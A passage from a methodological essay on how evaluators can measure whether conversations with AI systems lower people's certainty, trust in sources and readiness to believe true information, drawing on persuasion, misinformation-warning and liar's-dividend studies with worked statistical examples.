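Less certain people aren't always less active, either. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, combined six studies about Covid-19 in which up to 1,496 people rated their willingness to do 20 things in support of their views, from wearing a mask to sacrificing their lives. People who were more certain were more willing to take the moderate actions but less willing to take the extreme ones. These are correlations between people's own ratings, so they don't show that losing certainty makes anyone more willing to take extreme actions. But Petty and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who wrote about animal testing with their weaker hand, which earlier research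 had found to undermine confidence, then wrote longer messages to win others over. A vaccine supporter whose confidence an AI has shaken might likewise argue for vaccines more than before.

People who become more certain may also become easier to persuade. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has. According to Petty and colleagues, its experiments found that certainty made people with one-sided views harder to persuade and people with mixed feelings easier to persuade. If an AI leaves a woman certain that there are good arguments for and against a vaccine, the next argument against it may persuade her more easily.

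### Experiments that measured confidence

*Artificial Influence?* is a preregistered study of whether an AI can make people less certain of false beliefs. Its 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Those who received the treatment exchanged up to five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. The researchers told some that their partner was ChatGPT, others that it was an expert on the topic, and others that it was a fellow participant who disagreed with them. Certainty fell in all three groups, and 29% switched to the accurate version of the belief. The supposed expert lowered certainty more than the supposed fellow participant did, while the ChatGPT label made no significant difference.

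In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) gives a first-hand account of the study. Participants chose the statement they considered "most true", and one of them moved from saying that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election to saying that there was not. This choice changes only when a participant comes to consider a different statement most true, so only the certainty rating can measure smaller changes in belief. Certainty fell for all the false beliefs associated with Democrats and for all but two of those associated with Republicans, which concerned the causes of climate change and the safety of Covid-19 vaccines.

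These participants began with a false or unsupported belief, so losing certainty was generally good for them. An evaluator of manufactured doubt also needs to know whether the same AI could make people less certain of something true, which this study doesn't show.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another experiment, in which GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people. The researchers told it to strengthen some people's views on issues such as housing and immigration, to weaken others', and to have a non-political conversation with the rest. It lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of being able to raise it. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction more than It Reinforces It*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and put the average loss at about 4 percentage points.

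People who start at the top of a confidence scale can only go down, which can make AI look better at spreading doubt than conviction. *Confronting Core Issues* ran into this problem when it used GPT-3 to identify each participant's most deeply held attitudes. Participants could rate these at the maximum for certainty, so the paper developed two other measures with more room for change. A scale that stops too soon can also hide doubt, because someone who is far surer than "extremely certain" could lose a good deal of certainty and still tick the top box.

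Wu and colleagues measured shifts in belief as well as changes of side. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, and the AI was always right about the facts. Participants shifted towards the AI's side by an average of 15.4 points for facts and 10.9 for opinions.

In all, 19.3% of answers moved away from the AI's side, and these "deviations" may include some of the doubt an evaluator is looking for. If someone is 90% sure of a true claim and drops to 70% after the AI hesitantly confirms it, that counts as a deviation. It also counts if someone who thinks the claim is false becomes surer that it is false after the AI disagrees. Hesitant answers from the AI led to 553 of the 1,407 deviations and highly confident ones to 425, although participants saw equal numbers of each. This fits the idea that a hesitant AI makes people doubt claims it supports.

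Some deviations were misunderstandings. Participants misread which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of trials, and when the researchers used the side participants thought it had taken, the deviations fell to 12.2%. Anyone with the data could separately count the people who lost confidence in a claim they knew the AI supported. The data can't show whether people became less certain without changing their rating, because the slider was the only measure of belief.

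Ratings taken only before and after a conversation also don't show what happens during it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a tool that asks for a new rating after every message from the AI. In the standard version, people rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100, then discussed it with GPT-5 for four turns. GPT-5 argued for the proposition if their first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

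The researchers then used a clustering method to sort 84 people by how their ratings changed. One group of 44 barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's side on average. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back, ending about 44 points closer on average. The average for all 84 is about 23 points, which describes neither group well. But this type of clustering always produces as many groups as the researchers ask for, so the real division may be less sharp.

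Because of the drift back, a before-and-after test can understate the doubt an AI causes. If a woman's confidence in a claim falls from 95 to 55 after the AI's first message and recovers to 80 by the fourth, the test will record a loss of 15 points. Outside an experiment, she might have closed the chat after the first message, with her confidence still at 55.

PersuasionTrace would still miss a loss of certainty, since it measures only agreement. Most of its propositions, such as "Social media are making people stupid", also have no established answer, so a fall in agreement can't be classed as harmful or warranted.

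### Falls in confidence that the AI did not cause

People who say they are very sure of a claim tend to report less confidence when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between. This effect is called regression to the mean. Suppose 100 people are each typically about 80% sure of a claim, but their answers vary, so that on any given day half say 90% and half say 70%. A researcher recruits only those who say 90% and asks them again a week later. Half of them now say 70%, so the group's average has dropped by ten points without any conversation. This is a particular risk in designs like that of Moore and colleagues, where the AI always argues against the person's starting position, because any drift towards the middle looks like persuasion.

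The main remedy is a control group recruited by the same rule. Moore and colleagues had people rate one proposition while discussing something unrelated, but they collected some of their groups at different times, which weakens the comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money, then randomly assigned whether each person talked with an AI before deciding. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked with the standard AI than if they talked with no one. Without the no-chat group, regression to the mean could have explained the result. The AI also made people more confident that they had decided well, so people can move away from their first leaning while gaining confidence.

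An evaluator can also ask everyone twice before the conversation, use one answer to decide whom to include, and use the other as the baseline. Wu and colleagues marked each person's earlier answer on the slider when they asked again. This prevents changes caused by forgetting the earlier answer, but people who have begun to doubt may keep their old answer to stay consistent.

Careless answers cause a similar problem near the top of the scale. If a group starts at 95% and 4% of its members click at random the second time, the average falls by about 1.8 points. The control conversation should therefore be about as long and tiring as the real one.

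Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Someone who has just heard a chatbot list a vaccine's risks for 15 minutes can tell that her confidence rating is supposed to fall. To measure this effect, researchers can tell a random half of participants that they expect confidence to fall and the other half that they expect it to rise. If the two halves give similar ratings, participants probably weren't trying to please the researchers.

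Asking people directly whether the conversation lowered their confidence is a mistake. Moore and colleagues warn that people may answer a different question from the one asked. For example, someone who has always disliked a vaccine may say that the AI put her off it. Asking people what they would have thought without the conversation reduces this bias. Petty and colleagues also mention a less obvious measure of certainty, a timed test of whether people associate a subject more quickly with words like "sure" or with words like "doubtful".

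Money gives people a reason to report what they really believe. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which a person expects to earn the most by stating her true credence, and the Brier score can supply one. Suppose the evaluator pays £1 minus the Brier score in pounds, and a woman's real credence is 60%:

- If she reports 60%, she can expect £0.76 on average.
- If she reports 95%, she can expect about £0.64.
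- If she reports 50%, she gets £0.75 whatever the answer turns out to be.

A payment scheme that looks equally fair can encourage exaggeration. If the evaluator paid £1 times the probability that the woman gave to the right answer, she could expect £0.52 for honestly reporting 60% and £0.60 for claiming to be 100% sure, so participants would hide their doubts to earn more. For the factual claims, Wu and colleagues apparently paid a bonus for being on the right side of 50, and such a bonus gives people no reason to distinguish 55% from 95%.

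When people are paid by the Brier score, those who dislike risk may report less confidence than they have. Reporting 50% instead of 60% lowers the woman's expected payment by only a penny and makes the amount certain. The evaluator would mistake the lower report for doubt, but can largely avoid the problem by using the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Paying by the score also requires a known answer, which is why Moore and colleagues found it hard to reward accuracy on their mostly subjective propositions. Honest certainty ratings can't be rewarded this way, because there is nothing to check them against.

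The hardest case is a participant who distrusts scientists because of the AI. She may assume that the evaluator's answer key follows the official view, and report 95% confidence to earn the bonus when her real confidence is 55%. Offering the bonus to a random half of participants would show whether it changes people's answers, but not which answers are sincere.

Asking people how sure they are after every message may hide more doubt than it creates. Repeating the question might create doubt by suggesting that there is something to be unsure about, but most of the evidence suggests the opposite. The experiments on clarity and correctness link repeated expression to a clearer sense of one's own attitude, and Tormala and Rucker cite research in which it made attitudes more extreme. Moore and colleagues suspect that repeated ratings may encourage people to keep their answers stable.

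An evaluator can test whether repeated questions affect people's ratings by asking a random half of participants to rate their confidence after every message and the rest only at the start and end. Some participants could also skip the opening question, which removes any effect of asking beforehand but makes the results less precise. If ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, a comparison without the first rating needs nearly three times as many people for the same precision.

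She could also look for doubt in what participants write. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) scored how certain each participant message sounded, on a five-point scale, in conversations with an AI that prompts people to reflect. Certainty averaged 4.11 in people's first messages and 4.32 in their last, with a slight dip in the middle. It fell from start to end in 24% of sessions and rose in 36%. This method requires no extra work from participants, but wording is an ambiguous guide to belief. In an earlier analysis of the same trial, people who used the AI scored higher on both tentative language and language that expresses certainty, so a researcher who counted only the tentative words would have concluded that the AI made people doubt.

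## Measuring lost trust in sources and in true information

After talking with an AI, a woman can still be 95% sure that a vaccine is safe but be less willing to listen to her doctor. She may trust that doctor less, trust doctors in general less, or be slower to believe true information from any source. An evaluator needs separate questions for each, because one can change without the others. For example, a patient who catches his doctor in a mistake may still trust other doctors, and someone who tells pollsters that the media always lie may believe most of what she reads.

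### Questions and behaviour

It costs nothing to say that one trusts or distrusts a newspaper, so the table pairs each question with something the person does.

| Outcome | Sample question | Behavioural counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a named source | "Out of 100 factual statements your doctor makes about medicines, how many would you expect to be accurate?" | She estimates a number, sees her doctor's figure, and can revise her estimate |
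| Trust in a class of sources | The same question about "doctors in this country" or "national newspapers" | She chooses one of several articles on a new subject, written by a doctor, a blogger or a company |
| Readiness to believe true information | "Is this headline accurate?", for a mixture of true and false headlines with no source shown | She decides whether to bet part of a bonus on each headline being true |

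Trust in a source covers both its accuracy and its honesty, and an AI can attack either. Saying that doctors are too busy to read new research attacks their accuracy, while saying that drug companies pay them attacks their honesty. The question "How much do you trust doctors?" would show a fall in trust in both cases but not which kind of trust fell, so the evaluator should add a question about honesty, such as "If your doctor knew of a serious side effect, how likely is it that she would tell you?"

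The revised estimate in the first row can be used to measure how much weight a person gives a source. Suppose the woman guesses that a treatment helps 40 patients in 100, her doctor says 60, and she changes her answer to 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 points towards her doctor's figure, which is a weight of 75%. If people who talked with the AI give doctors a weight of 25% on similar questions and the control group still gives them 75%, the AI has reduced doctors' influence, regardless of how much people say they trust doctors.

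Choices between sources are easy to record but harder to interpret. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) reviews how researchers evaluate warnings about misinformation. One measure, the "alternative visit rate", is how often people look at another source after seeing a warning. A person who leaves a newspaper's website for another site may be checking a story or may have given up on the newspaper. The evaluator therefore needs to know which source the person went to and whether it was reliable.

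Zubairu and colleagues also point out that trust ratings often fail to separate distrust of the flagged content from distrust of the warning. Similarly, when an AI criticises doctors, some people will think less of doctors and others less of the AI, so the evaluator should ask about trust in both.

She should also ask about a few sources the AI never mentioned, such as weather forecasters. If trust in doctors falls and trust in forecasters doesn't, the AI's argument probably reduced trust only in sources on its subject. If both fall by the same amount compared with the control group, people may have become warier in general.

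### Scepticism and better judgement

Readiness to believe true information takes more care to measure, because people reject more false headlines both when they get better at spotting falsehoods and when they start doubting everything. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish the two cases.

The theory assumes that every headline strikes a reader as more or less plausible. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reader accepts any headline that passes her personal threshold. Two numbers describe her:

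- d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average plausibility of true and false headlines, measured in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a d′ of 0 means she is guessing.
- c is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A negative c means that she accepts headlines readily, and a positive c means that she is reluctant to.

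To calculate d′ and c, the evaluator converts each percentage into a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. d′ is the z-score for true headlines minus that for false ones, and c is the average of the two with its sign reversed.

Suppose people accept 80% of true headlines and 30% of false ones before a conversation with an AI, and 65% and 16% afterwards.

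- Before, the z-scores are 0.84 and −0.52. So d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37 before rounding, and c is −(0.84 − 0.52) ÷ 2 = −0.16.
- Afterwards, the z-scores are 0.39 and −0.99. So d′ is 0.39 + 0.99 = 1.38, and c is −(0.39 − 0.99) ÷ 2 = 0.30.

People's ability to tell true headlines from false ones has hardly changed. They have become indiscriminately sceptical, raising their threshold for accepting headlines and so rejecting more of both kinds. If they had still accepted 80% of true headlines but only 16% of false ones, d′ would have risen to 1.84.

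In a test that used only false headlines, the conversation would look like a success, because belief in them fell by almost half. Accuracy would barely change, from 75% to 74.5%, if the test had equal numbers of true and false headlines. Outside the test, most people see far more true headlines than false ones. In a feed of 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, the same people would have made 21 mistakes before the conversation and 33 after it, because they would have believed one or two fewer false headlines but rejected 13 or 14 more true ones.

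Researchers who collect ratings instead of yes-or-no answers often use AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%, and a d′ of 1.37 corresponds to about 83%. A simpler measure is the average rating of true headlines minus the average rating of false ones. That difference shrinks if people start avoiding the ends of the scale, even if they still rank the headlines just as well.

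The evaluator also needs enough headlines of each kind. If someone accepts all ten true headlines, the z-score of their acceptance rate is infinite. Researchers usually fix this by adding half an acceptance and half a rejection to the person's counts for true headlines and for false ones. With only three or four headlines of each kind, this adjustment influences the result too much relative to the person's answers.

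Language models also show the pattern in the example. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested ways of making models less susceptible to misinformation. On one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, three of the treatments raised c by about 0.3 but changed AUC by less than half a percentage point. One of the three was an unrelated message, which would have seemed to work if the test had included only false claims.

### Warnings and lessons that lowered belief in true news

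Most of the evidence on indiscriminate scepticism in people comes from attempts to protect them from misinformation. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022) describes a large 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, in which a general warning about misleading information on social media made both false and true headlines seem less accurate. Labels on particular headlines, such as "Rated false", lowered belief in those headlines more than the general warning did and did not affect belief in unlabelled ones. A general warning doesn't identify which headlines are false, so people have little choice but to doubt more of what they read.

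A 2021 experiment by Greene and Murphy found neither such harm nor any benefit from a general warning. Participants read four true and four false stories about Covid-19, and seeing the warning beforehand did not change how truthful they found any of them.

Longer lessons can have the same problem. Johansson and colleagues report that 18 months after a media literacy programme in Ukraine, adults who had taken part were 13% more likely to identify a fake story correctly. People who had merely become more suspicious would also do better on that measure. The review raises this concern about online games that teach players the tricks of misinformation, because some reanalyses suggested that the games made players more cautious about all news. It recommends measuring how well people tell true content from false. The evidence on these games and similar lessons is still mixed. *A misinformation playbook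 sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis that found people got better at telling the two apart, an earlier reanalysis that found only more scepticism, and a trial in which a lesson worked only when researchers also reminded people to think about accuracy.

An experiment published in 2024 tested several common measures against misinformation on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each treatment group saw a realistic social media post containing a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Each type of post had a standard version and a new version meant to cause less unintended doubt. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims, and their trust in institutions such as journalists and scientists.

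In the United States, a fact-check that emphasised who had made a false claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 on the rating scale and ratings of true claims by 0.11. The drop for true claims is a harm, but people still became better at telling true claims from false ones. The new version of the media literacy tips, which taught people to spot biased news, did worse, lowering ratings of true claims by 0.10 with no clear effect on false ones. Overall, the new versions did little better than the old ones. Results in Poland were similar to those in the United States, but no effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant.

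Trust in institutions hardly changed in any of the three countries, but belief in true claims fell in two of them. An evaluator who had asked only about trust in journalists and scientists would have missed this scepticism. However, when the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had gone.

A lesson on recognising fake news seems to have affected men and women differently in Lahore, Pakistan. Ali and Qazi (2021), in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, recruited 750 social media users from low- and middle-income areas. A third watched a three-minute video about recognising fake news. Another third watched the video and then went through three fake stories with an interviewer, who told them which they had got right and what showed that each story was fake. The rest received no lesson. Everyone judged a new set of stories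 about a week later, and again four to six weeks after that.

The video alone had no detectable effect. The video with feedback improved people's identification of fake stories by about 0.14 standard deviations. Their identification of true stories fell by about 0.05, which could easily be chance. Ali and Qazi then checked whether people were calling more stories fake overall. Among those who received feedback, men labeled more of the fake stories as fake, but not more of the true ones. Women labeled more of the true stories as fake, by 0.13 standard deviations, and their increase for fake stories was no larger than that.

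The evidence that the lesson raised women's threshold more than men's is stronger than the evidence that it improved only men's discernment. The estimated improvement in discernment is so imprecise for each sex that the difference between them could be chance.

The trial also shows how the mix of stories can make a lesson look more effective than it is. About 65% of the answers concerned fake stories, so someone who called every story fake would have been right about 65% of the time. The researchers addressed this by simulating people who guessed. If the group with feedback had called 75% of stories fake at random, it would have done about as well on fake stories as the real group did. It would also have done about one standard deviation worse on true stories, but the real group did not.

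Fifteen months after the lessons, Ali and Qazi interviewed most of the participants again by telephone about Covid-19. Those who had received feedback reported more trust in formal sources, such as the World Health Organization and the government, than the control group did. So a lesson that may have made some people doubt true stories on social media doesn't appear to have reduced their trust in formal sources.

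### Lessons that improved judgement

More recent studies have set out to improve people's judgement without making them doubt what is true. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on recognising AI-generated images on 1,200 Americans, some of whom received no lesson. Everyone then sorted 15 images, 5 real and 10 fake. The most effective lesson described common errors, such as merged fingers, and showed an example of each. People who received it identified 74% of the fakes, compared with 61% for people who received no lesson. They recognised 80% of the real photographs, compared with 84% for the group without a lesson.

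The researchers later repeated the experiment with 600 people. The table shows the main results for two of the lessons. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the group averages, so they are approximate.

| Experiment and group | Real images accepted | Fakes accepted as real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no lesson | 84% | 39% | 1.28 | −0.35 |
| Original, illustrated tips | 80% | 26% | 1.49 | −0.09 |
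| Repeat, no lesson | 83% | 32% | 1.45 | −0.24 |
| Repeat, illustrated tips | 83% | 19% | 1.84 | −0.04 |
| Repeat, game | 75% | 22% | 1.43 | 0.05 |

The illustrated tips made people better at telling real images from fakes in both experiments. They also made people more cautious. In the repeat experiment, this caution did no visible harm because people's improved judgement made up for it.

The game had players search for the same errors against the clock. In the repeat experiment, it raised detection of fakes from 68% to 78%, but d′ did not change. As in the headlines example, the players had only become more suspicious, and they rejected a quarter of the real photographs.

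Geissler and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that their tips don't make people more sceptical of real images. They tested whether accuracy on real images stayed within five percentage points of the control group's, and all of these tests in the original experiment were inconclusive. For the illustrated tips, the data were compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. Failing to find a loss is weak evidence that there was none unless the experiment was large enough to detect one.

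The playbook study by Guo and colleagues did pass such a test. They analysed over 214,000 fact-checked claims to find which persuasion strategies appear most often and in what combinations, then wrote a briefing on the results. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to read the briefing, the briefing with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false, the reminder alone, a standard prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Each person then rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones, which GPT-4o had written, on a scale from 1 to 7.

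The average rating of true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups. The differences were small enough to pass the researchers' preregistered equivalence test, which is good evidence that the briefing didn't make people more cynical.

The evidence that the full briefing helped is weaker. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider after it than after no briefing, but a difference that size could easily be chance. AUC rose from 76% to 80%, which was barely statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) but didn't widen on familiar ones. People were also more likely to drop out if they had to study the strategies, so those who finished may have been unusually motivated.

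The reminder may be what protects belief in true claims, although the only evidence for this comes from a language model. When Guo and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 and its ratings of false claims didn't fall. With the reminder, its ratings of true claims rose. People who received the strategies without the reminder showed no loss of belief in true claims, so leaving it out may not make people doubt true information.

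Discernment can also decline without any increase in scepticism. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge news items with an AI's help in three sessions over four weeks. The AI improved their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it. After each session they judged new items alone, and by the fourth week their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Almost all of the decline came from accepting more fake items. Their accuracy on real items held steady, so a test that used only true information would have missed the decline. The study had no group that judged news without AI for four weeks, so tiredness or boredom may explain part of the decline.

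### Doubt that comes from AI

The studies of warnings and lessons show how to measure scepticism, but few experiments have measured whether AI lowers trust in anyone other than itself. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports one that did. The researchers offered 135 American adults a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

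When CareBot agreed, participants found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they thought the medical question was more uncertain and the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. The increase in uncertainty was especially strong among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

Of the two reactions to disagreement, uncertainty about the treatment is a loss of confidence in a claim, while thinking the doctor lazy is a loss of trust in a specific source, which could outlast the consultation. The experiment did not measure whether participants came to think less of doctors in general, and Tutella does not give effect sizes. Patients may also react differently to a doctor they have known for years.

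Some of this doubt was reasonable. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree about whether a treatment suits a patient, exactly one of them is right. The odds that it is the doctor are (0.9 × 0.2) to (0.1 × 0.8), or 2.25 to 1, so the patient's confidence in the doctor's advice should fall from 90% to about 69%. If the AI's opinion is no better than a coin toss, her confidence should stay at 90%. People who think machines are more accurate should lose more confidence in their doctor's advice when a machine disagrees with it, but whether that loss is justified depends on how accurate the machine really is. The inference that the doctor is lazy is harder to defend, since CareBot's opinion contained no information about how hard the doctor had worked.

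AI can also reduce trust without mentioning any source. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick reported an experiment in which about 2,000 people in Britain watched a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the full video, which reveals the trick at the end, and others saw one of two shorter cuts without the ending. About one in six believed that Obama had really said it, while about a third said they didn't know. The shorter cuts left more people unsure, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

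The video left twice as many people in doubt as it deceived, so an evaluator who counted only the deceived would have missed the larger group. The evidence that uncertainty lowered trust is weaker, because the researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty. People who already distrusted social media may have been readier to say they didn't know. It may also be sensible to trust news on social media a little less after watching a convincing fake.

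A field experiment reported by Filipe Campante and colleagues in 2025 compared what readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, said about trust with what they did. A random group of readers learned how difficult it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news fell by 0.1, including their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet their daily visits to its website and app rose by about 2.5%, and after five months they had cancelled about a third fewer subscriptions than the control group.

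The readers' behaviour makes sense if they were comparing sources. Someone who thinks her newspaper has become slightly less reliable, and everything else online much less reliable, has more reason to read the newspaper. An evaluator who only asked about trust might have concluded that the lesson drove readers away, and one who only counted visits would have missed the fall in trust. To find out whether an AI has damaged a source's standing, evaluators should therefore also ask people to compare sources, for instance by choosing which of several newspapers they would check first after hearing a rumour.

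These readers already valued the newspaper, and the lesson was about images, not the newspaper's honesty. If a chatbot told them that the newspaper's journalists invent quotations, they might well trust the paper less and visit it less often.

### Comparing trust with reliability

A loss of trust, like a loss of confidence, can be an improvement, because people can trust a source too much. If an AI persuades someone that a website selling herbal cancer cures is unreliable, they trust the site less and are better off.

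This is why the first question in the table asks for a number out of 100. Suppose people expect 97 of 100 factual statements in a newspaper to be accurate, and fact-checkers find that the true figure is about 90. An AI that lowers people's estimate to 91 has made it more accurate, while one that lowers it to 60 has made it much less accurate. A rating such as "I trust this newspaper a great deal" has no correct value, so an evaluator using one could not tell these cases apart.

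Finding the true figure takes a manageable amount of work. If fact-checkers examine a random sample of 100 statements and find 90 accurate, the newspaper's actual accuracy is probably between about 84% and 96%. That range is narrow enough to show that 60% is too low, but too wide to choose between 91% and 95%. The sample has to be random because fact-checkers normally pick statements that look suspicious. Honesty is harder to score, but an evaluator can check some of it, such as how often a newspaper corrects its mistakes or a researcher discloses who paid for a study.

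A class of sources such as "the media" includes careful newspapers and careless ones, so a fall in trust in the whole class could be good or bad. It's more useful to ask people about a reliable member of the class and an unreliable one. Suppose one outlet is accurate 95% of the time and another 60%, and people start by estimating 80% and 65%. If an AI lowers both estimates by 15 points, people's error on the good outlet doubles from 15 points to 30, and their error on the bad one grows from 5 to 10. The gap between the two estimates stays at 15 points, so people have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the outlets apart. An AI that lowered only the second estimate, to 60%, would have made it accurate and widened the gap to 20 points, closer to the true gap of 35.

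The threshold c needs a similar comparison, because the best threshold depends on how much false information there is. The c that minimizes mistakes is the natural logarithm of the ratio of false headlines to true ones, divided by d′. It is 0 when true and false headlines are equally common. The c of 0.30 in the earlier example would be best if about 60% of headlines were false, but it is far too high for most news. It could still be reasonable for someone reading health advice from strangers, or for anyone who would lose much more by believing a falsehood than by missing a truth.

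The usual tests may therefore encourage the suspicion that researchers are trying to measure. About two-thirds of the items were false in the Lahore trial and in the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Geissler and colleagues. Participants who notice this have good reason to raise their threshold for believing an item during the test, even if they wouldn't do so when reading the news at home. To measure how an AI affects people's everyday judgement, evaluators should use mostly true headlines, and they will need more headlines in total to include enough false ones.

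## Measuring what people do when they doubt

A woman who starts to doubt a vaccine may simply put off her appointment, which a researcher wouldn't notice as readily as campaigning against the vaccine or giving money to people who do. Similarly, a voter who can't tell which candidate is lying may not vote, and a politician may survive a scandal because too few people are sure enough of the facts to turn against him.

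Researchers who count only actions that support the AI's side will miss all of these people. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, for instance, the count didn't change if someone who would have signed the opposing petition signed nothing. Counting donations to the AI's cause also misses them, because someone who has become unsure keeps her money.

### Ways to record inaction

An evaluator can instead give people the chance to do something they would normally do, and record who doesn't do it. She needs a control group, because many people put things off even without an AI's influence.

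| Outcome | How to record it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Let people act now or later, and note when they do | They are busy |
| Abstention | Offer "neither" alongside both sides | They don't care about the issue |
| Choosing the default | Decide at random what happens to people who do nothing | They take the default as advice |
| Giving up a search | Provide several documents, and note who stops before reaching the answer | They are bored, or think they know enough |
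| Paying for information | Sell a reliable report for part of the bonus | They are curious |

Varying the default helps to separate doubt from opposition. If an AI convinces people that a vaccine is dangerous, they will cancel an appointment that the researchers have made for them. If it only leaves them undecided, they will probably keep that appointment, but fail to make one if they have to do it themselves.

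Doubt can make people seek more information or stop looking for it, and how much they will pay for information helps to show which. Suppose a woman wins £1 if she correctly judges whether a claim is true. At 95% confidence she can expect to win 95p, so a report that settled the question would be worth 5p to her. At 55% it would be worth 45p. If she is only 55% sure and still won't pay 10p for the report, she may not care about the money, or she may think that no report could settle anything, which is the attitude the cigarette companies hoped for.

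The offer has to come before the decision, when the information is still useful. At the end of one experiment described below, the researchers offered links on how to spot fake news and deepfakes, and fewer than 2% of people clicked them. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, an evaluator would need about 2,300 people in each group.

### The liar's dividend

The best-developed experiments on doubt and its consequences concern political scandals. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gains by calling real evidence fake. Realistic AI fakes make such a claim more plausible, and it can help without fully convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander on trial who says someone cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order.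 The claim can help him even if the judges never accept it, presumably because the court has to spend time checking it.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether the tactic works for politicians. They ran five preregistered experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant watched a video or read a text version of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Participants then saw a response that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician.

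In four experiments, the politician either said nothing or claimed in one of two ways that the story was false. One claim stressed uncertainty. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), the researchers' own summary, quotes it as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters. The remaining experiment compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation.

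Participants rated their agreement with several statements on a five-point scale. Four were about support (whether participants would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician), two about belief in the story, and two about trust in the media. The table gives the effects for text reports in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Support | Belief in the story | Trust in the media |
|---|---|---|---|
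| Uncertainty claim, against silence | +0.17 | −0.15 in one experiment, no clear change in three | No clear change |
| Rallying claim, against silence | +0.21 | −0.14 in one experiment, otherwise no clear change | No clear change |
| Uncertainty claim, against an apology | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Plain denial, against an apology | +0.05 (could be chance) | −0.25 | −0.09 |

Calling the story fake worked better than silence or an apology. It also worked slightly better than a plain denial, but that difference could be due to chance, so claiming misinformation may add little to an ordinary lie. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the story with no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a response calling it fake.

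When people had watched a video, the claim showed a benefit over silence in only one of four comparisons. In that one, from November 2022, the rallying version raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then more people had heard of deepfakes, but the midterm elections had also just taken place and may have made people more partisan.

*Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* breaks the results down by party and shows that much of this benefit came from people who stopped opposing the politician without becoming supporters. Among independents who read a text report in the November 2022 replication of the first experiment, the uncertainty claim reduced the share who opposed the politician from 58% to 46%. The neutral share rose from 31% to 41%, but the supportive share rose only from 11% to 13%, so counting only supporters would have missed most of the effect. Among members of the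 politician's own party, the supportive share rose more, from 23% to 40%.

Willingness to donate was the least useful of the four measures of support. The effect on it was smaller than on the other three, so including it made the combined effect look weaker. Few people want to give money to a politician in a scandal, whatever they think of the evidence. The researchers also didn't ask whether people would stay at home or vote for an opponent, so we can't tell from the neutral answers how many votes a politician would have kept. In all of the answers, people were saying what they would do, and the politicians they were asked about no longer hold office.

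### A benefit with video

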